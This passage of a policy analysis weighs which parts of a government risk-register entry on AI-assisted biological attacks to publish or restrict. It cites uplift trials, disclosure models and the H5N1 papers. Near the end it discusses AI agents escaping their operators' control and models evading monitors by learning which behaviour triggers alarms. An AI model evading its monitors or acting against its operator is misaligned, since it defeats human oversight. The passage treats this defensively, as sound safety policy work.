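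Suppose instead that the field lists weaknesses in the country's defences. The gain is still 0.2 points, but a hostile reader would very probably learn something new (q = 0.8) and could do more with it (u = 1 point). The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points, four times the gain, so officials should withhold the list. The table shows how the decision changes with u when d stays at 0.2.

| u (percentage points) | Cost if q = 0.1 | Verdict | Cost if q = 0.8 | Verdict |
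|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Publish | 0.08 | Publish |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | Publish | 0.2 | Even |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Publish | 0.4 | Withhold |
| 1 | 0.1 | Publish | 0.8 | Withhold |
| 2 | 0.2 | Even | 1.6 | Withhold |
| 3 | 0.3 | Withhold | 2.4 | Withhold |

Publishing is the better choice when u is below d ÷ q, which is 2 points if q is 0.1 and 0.25 points if q is 0.8. Officials will seldom know u precisely, but they can still publish if every plausible value lies below d ÷ q. If the plausible values lie on both sides, they have reason to wait, because publication is irreversible.

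A field can pass this test and still belong in a restricted version. Suppose d is 0.2, q is 0.8 and u is 0.2. The expected harm from publication is 0.16 points, which leaves a net gain of 0.04. If officials instead briefed a few developers, they might get 0.15 points of the defensive gain, and q would fall to 0.05, the chance of a leak. The expected harm would then be 0.01 and the net gain 0.14. Briefing works better here because a few firms can do most of the defending.

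Some defenders reduce the damage from an attack but not its likelihood. If the chance of an attack is p and a hospital's preparations would avoid a share r of the harm, they are worth about as much as cutting that chance by p × r. With p at 1% and r at 10%, that is 0.1 percentage points. The formula leaves out the benefit of the same preparations in a natural outbreak.

### Estimating q and u

The legal scholar Peter Swire published a simpler version of this test in 2004. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he started from the conflict between computer security experts' view that there is no security through obscurity and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships." He resolved it by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. Open-source programmers publish their code because defenders gain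 much and attackers little. Armies keep secrets because the reverse is true. Under his model, information that would help both sides a lot should be shared with a limited group, and information that would help neither side much is in effect already public.

Swire's help to defenders corresponds to d, and his help to attackers to q × u. He ranked both only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so his model cannot settle close cases. But it does explain why secrecy lasts longer for some hazards than for others. Secrecy works best against a first attack and fails when attackers can easily probe a defence and learn from each attempt. A hacker can try a firewall thousands of times, but nobody can rehearse a biological attack on a real country that way, so a secret about biological defences should keep its value longer.

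*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks these quantities into factors. Its discussion of AI is dated. It grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students rebuilt the model and published their version to show that the delay was futile. But the paper's factors are still useful. The value of q depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. The size of u depends on whether they can understand the knowledge and what else they would need to use it.

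Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that q is low because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole research community to make. By the same reasoning, a British official should not treat a sensitive field of the entry as harmless just because another government might release it.

They also argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to find it themselves. An estimate of u based on complete beginners, or on a hostile state's scientists, could therefore miss these people. On defence, the paper contrasts software, which a company can often repair within weeks, with viruses that have no vaccine. Warnings about such a virus do less good, which lowers d.

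The best direct evidence on u for biology comes from a laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Of these participants, 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

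Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference well within what chance would produce. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so they got further even though they rarely finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

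These results give a rough ceiling on u for the public part of the entry. A statement that AI can help with a biological attack can do little more than send a reader to an AI model, so it can hardly add more than the model itself does. If a person's chance of success without AI is b, and AI multiplies it by R, then:

u = b × (R − 1)

Suppose a novice has a 0.1% chance of success, an invented figure. If the trial's ratios for a laboratory task carried over to a whole attack, which nobody has shown, the increase in that chance, u, would be about 0.04 percentage points at the central estimate and 0.16 at the top of the range. Both are below the invented gain of 0.2, so officials could publish even if every hostile reader learned something new. For a more skilled person with a 1% chance, u would be between 0.42 and 1.62 points. The statement would still pass if q, the chance that a hostile reader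 learns something new from it, were 0.1, because 0.1 × 1.62 is about 0.16. If such a person were certain to learn something new from a field, that field would fail, because even 0.42 exceeds 0.2.

Officials should not rely on the trial for much more than this. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but too few people in either group succeeded for them to detect even a large effect reliably. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Developers have since released much more capable models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether coding agents can rebuild a biological tool from a short description. Agents that can do this would also raise u for fields that officials have already published.

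Officials with security clearance can estimate q better than scientists can. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a team that published an experiment on a mouse virus whose technique might also have made smallpox more dangerous. Neither the team nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about who might possess smallpox, so they could not properly judge the risk. Because officials' estimates draw on classified information, outsiders have difficulty checking them.

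### The eight fields

The table divides the example entry into public and closed versions. It lists the risk's owner with the gaps so outsiders know whom to ask about them.

| Field | Public version | Closed version | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The kind of attacker and the kind of help AI gives | Details of the attack (classified) | National Risk Register |
| Likelihood | A score from 1 to 5, with the two-year period stated | Percentage and judgements about attackers (classified) | National Risk Register |
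| Impact | One score from 1 to 5 | Breakdown for emergency planners (classified) | National Risk Register |
| Evidence of uplift | Conclusion, method and uncertainty | The tasks on which AI helped most (restricted) | Cyber forecasts |
| Test results | Whether any model has crossed the threshold | Scores (restricted) and questions (classified) | AISI's reports |
| Safeguards | The types in use | How well each one works (restricted) | Chemical plants |
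| Known gaps | The owner and the date of the next review | The gaps themselves (classified) | Nuclear sites |
| Expected measures | Advice to hospitals and other firms, and developers' duties in outline | Detailed criteria for developers (restricted) | Ofcom's codes and the American nuclear rule |

A published scenario could describe a person with limited training using a frontier model to plan the deliberate spread of a disease. Publishing even this might draw attention to the idea, but the head of MI5 has already spoken publicly about AI and weapons of this kind, so q is low. A more practical objection is that the description is too vague for a developer to test a model against. The classified scenario has to supply the detail, and officials have to turn it into tests.

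The likelihood score would reveal little about how to carry out an attack. It is also not tied to a particular target, so officials would not need to average it as they do the scores for attacks on infrastructure. A reader could compare the score with the one for biological attacks in general to estimate how much AI contributes. Developers would find that useful, and an attacker would learn only that the government is worried. The judgements behind the score should stay classified because they may depend on intelligence sources.

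Unlike the chemical plants' figures, a single national impact score doesn't identify a target. A score of 5 might attract someone who wants to kill many people, but the register already gives that score to a pandemic. Local resilience forums need a fuller breakdown, such as how many hospital beds an attack would fill, and they already have access to the classified assessment.

If officials published evidence of uplift only when it was small, readers would soon conclude that silence meant the uplift was large. Officials should commit in advance to publishing a conclusion in words, such as "little" or "substantial", whatever the tests find. The National Cyber Security Centre has graded the uplift from AI this way for attackers of differing skill. The objection is that "substantial" would attract people who had not considered using the models, but officials could reasonably delay that finding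 until developers had strengthened their safeguards. The trial is a precedent for publishing much more, since an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts reviewed the risk and cleared the paper. However, the trial's result was reassuring, and two of its funders, including the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, were represented on the board.

Developers have the strongest claim to the test results, because a score may trigger a costly duty that they need to be able to dispute. A company does not need its rivals' scores, and publishing them would show people which model to misuse. The public could still learn whether any model on sale had crossed the threshold. AISI should keep the test questions to itself, as it does now, so that nobody can train a model specifically to do well on them.

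The types of safeguard can be public, as they were for the chemical plants. Developers already describe many of them, including filters that block dangerous requests. Evidence of how well each one works should be restricted, because a user could exploit a weak filter the day the evidence was published. Publishing it would put pressure on careless companies, as publicity about toxic emissions seems to have done to some American plants. The emissions figures were safer to publish because a plant's neighbours could not use them to cause a leak.

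The known gaps fail the test most clearly. Officials should classify the full list and share a single gap, as restricted information, with a firm that can close it. The American nuclear regulator gives plant operators details of the threat that it withholds from people living nearby. The argument for publication is that gaps known only to officials can persist for years because nobody else presses for action. Scientific journals have sometimes accepted that argument. Holtcamp recounts that in 2005 the American health department asked a journal not to publish a paper about a possible attack on the milk supply, although the paper was meant to show how to protect the supply. The journal published it, arguing that the public should know of the danger. For this entry, publishing the owner's name and a review date would at least let Parliament ask whether the owner had acted.

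Expected measures should be mostly public, because firms cannot take steps they have not heard of. Hospitals could learn from the public version how to recognise an unusual cluster of illness and whom to call. Ofcom publishes recommended measures for platforms for the same reason. However, publishing a measure can reveal the gap it is meant to close. If officials told suppliers to start checking a certain type of order, a reader could infer that nobody had been checking it. Officials could avoid this by putting the general duty in a public rule and the specific checks in restricted guidance, as the American nuclear regulator does.

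### Existing rules for partial reporting

AI developers face a similar problem when they publish the results of their own safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 28-item checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and campaign groups. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

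Under the STREAM standard, a developer may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it states in the report that it has given them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and that body provides a statement about them. The standard also calls for a sample question from each test, but the developer may black out the dangerous parts as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a dangerous model can score full marks.

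This procedure would suit a government register. Next to each closed field, the public version could state what kind of information officials had withheld, who outside the department had read it and whether that reader agreed with the published summary. Many developers would have little extra work, because several already share test details with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Finding an independent reader would be harder. AISI can vouch for a company's results, but it now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which may also own the register. A parliamentary committee with access to the closed version would be more credible.

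The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, contain a looser rule. Companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out their commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). The exception applies only if the harm would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. Companies should still give fuller details to "trusted actors", including their home governments.

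The clause requires much the same weighing as d against q × u, with commercial harm added to the harms of disclosure. But each company does its own weighing, and no outsider has to approve the result. The reference to home governments also matters for Britain, because most frontier developers are American and a company could keep its promise by giving the details to the US government without telling the British government anything.

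Belfield shows how to divide a single topic under the clause. A company could state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only the government which security level it has reached. Officials could treat test results the same way, publishing the judgement and restricting the measurements.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a more detailed division among readers of closed information. Developers would tell only governments about their training methods, which are commercially sensitive. They would share evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent specialists. A developer would receive such information only if it contributed its own. A restricted version of the register could use the same condition to persuade companies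 to report. Including independent specialists would also help with a weakness of the American nuclear consultation, in which the industry had far more say over the draft threat than the plants' neighbours did.

### The bird flu papers and the missing channel

In 2011 two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed a large share of those known to have caught it. The laboratories submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board's members had clearance to read secret material.

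In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals publish the papers without key details and that scientists with a genuine need receive those details. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the journals agreed. *Science* set the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

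The government did not have such a plan ready. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that 22 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded unanimously on 17 February 2012 that nobody could set up such a system quickly. Most preferred to publish in full after a delay, but the board's chair, Paul Keim, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the American institute for infectious diseases, disagreed. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* notes that American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information were another obstacle.

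At the end of March, a little over three months after its first vote, the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. The official reason was that new information in the revised papers made the research look less dangerous. One member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that the board also found it "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job.

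A restricted version of a British register would be easier to set up in some ways, because the government would control the document and write it for a short list of companies instead of scientists around the world. It could also be quick. British banks and officials met privately and then published guidance within about two months of the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, but they could move that fast because their forum already existed. For the biological entry, officials would need to decide in advance who runs the channel and which people at each developer may read the material, and check whether export rules allow an American company to send it to its own staff abroad. They would also have to meet the other conditions for restricted sharing that the nuclear regulators satisfy, such as secure storage and vetted readers.

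Without a working channel for restricted access, officials would have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The bird flu papers came out in full because scientific journals publish by default. The British government keeps risk assessments closed by default, so a delay in arranging restricted access would more likely leave developers with nothing. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, asked at the time for a mechanism ready for the next dispute. The board urged the government to develop one promptly, even as it recommended publishing the papers.

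Under a later American policy, adopted in 2012, agencies review certain government-funded experiments for possible misuse before the work begins, because a finished paper is hard to contain. AISI could likewise decide which version will hold a test's results before it runs the test. Officials would then be less likely to keep a result secret because it was embarrassing.

### Entries on cyber attacks and loss of control

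An entry on AI-assisted cyber attacks would put more in the public version. Thousands of organisations can act on a warning, and officials cannot brief them all, so d is large and a restricted version would capture little of it. A warning about a particular flaw also becomes less useful to attackers as firms install the repair. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws they had disclosed to a limited group. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and spread faster. But they ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same, according to a summary on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog. This is probably because defenders also moved faster.

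The gap field could therefore have an expiry date. Officials would first tell the software's maker and the most exposed firms, then publish once a fix was available. The interval would have to be short, because the National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within days.

Some cyber gaps, like biological ones, are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Old control equipment in a waterworks can be as hard to replace. Officials should keep the details of such a gap restricted for years, even though it appears in a cyber entry.

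An entry on loss of control would concern an AI agent that escapes its limits and acts against its operator's wishes. This can happen without a hostile reader, since the danger comes mainly from developers who are careless or do not know what their systems can do. Published descriptions of past failures should make them more careful. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the same framework can cover unintended harm if careless users take the place of attackers. For most fields q × u would then be close to zero, and even a small defensive gain would justify publication. The scenario, the likelihood and most of the gaps could be public, including admissions that officials do not know how to shut down a runaway agent.

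The main exception is information that could help a model evade its monitors, such as exactly which behaviour triggers an alarm. Here q, the chance that the text reaches a model's training data or an agent's search results, is high. Nobody has measured u, the rise in the chance that the model escapes notice. Until someone does, officials should keep test questions and alarm settings restricted. They could measure u fairly directly by training one copy of a small model on the draft entry and another without it, then comparing how often each copy triggers the alarm.
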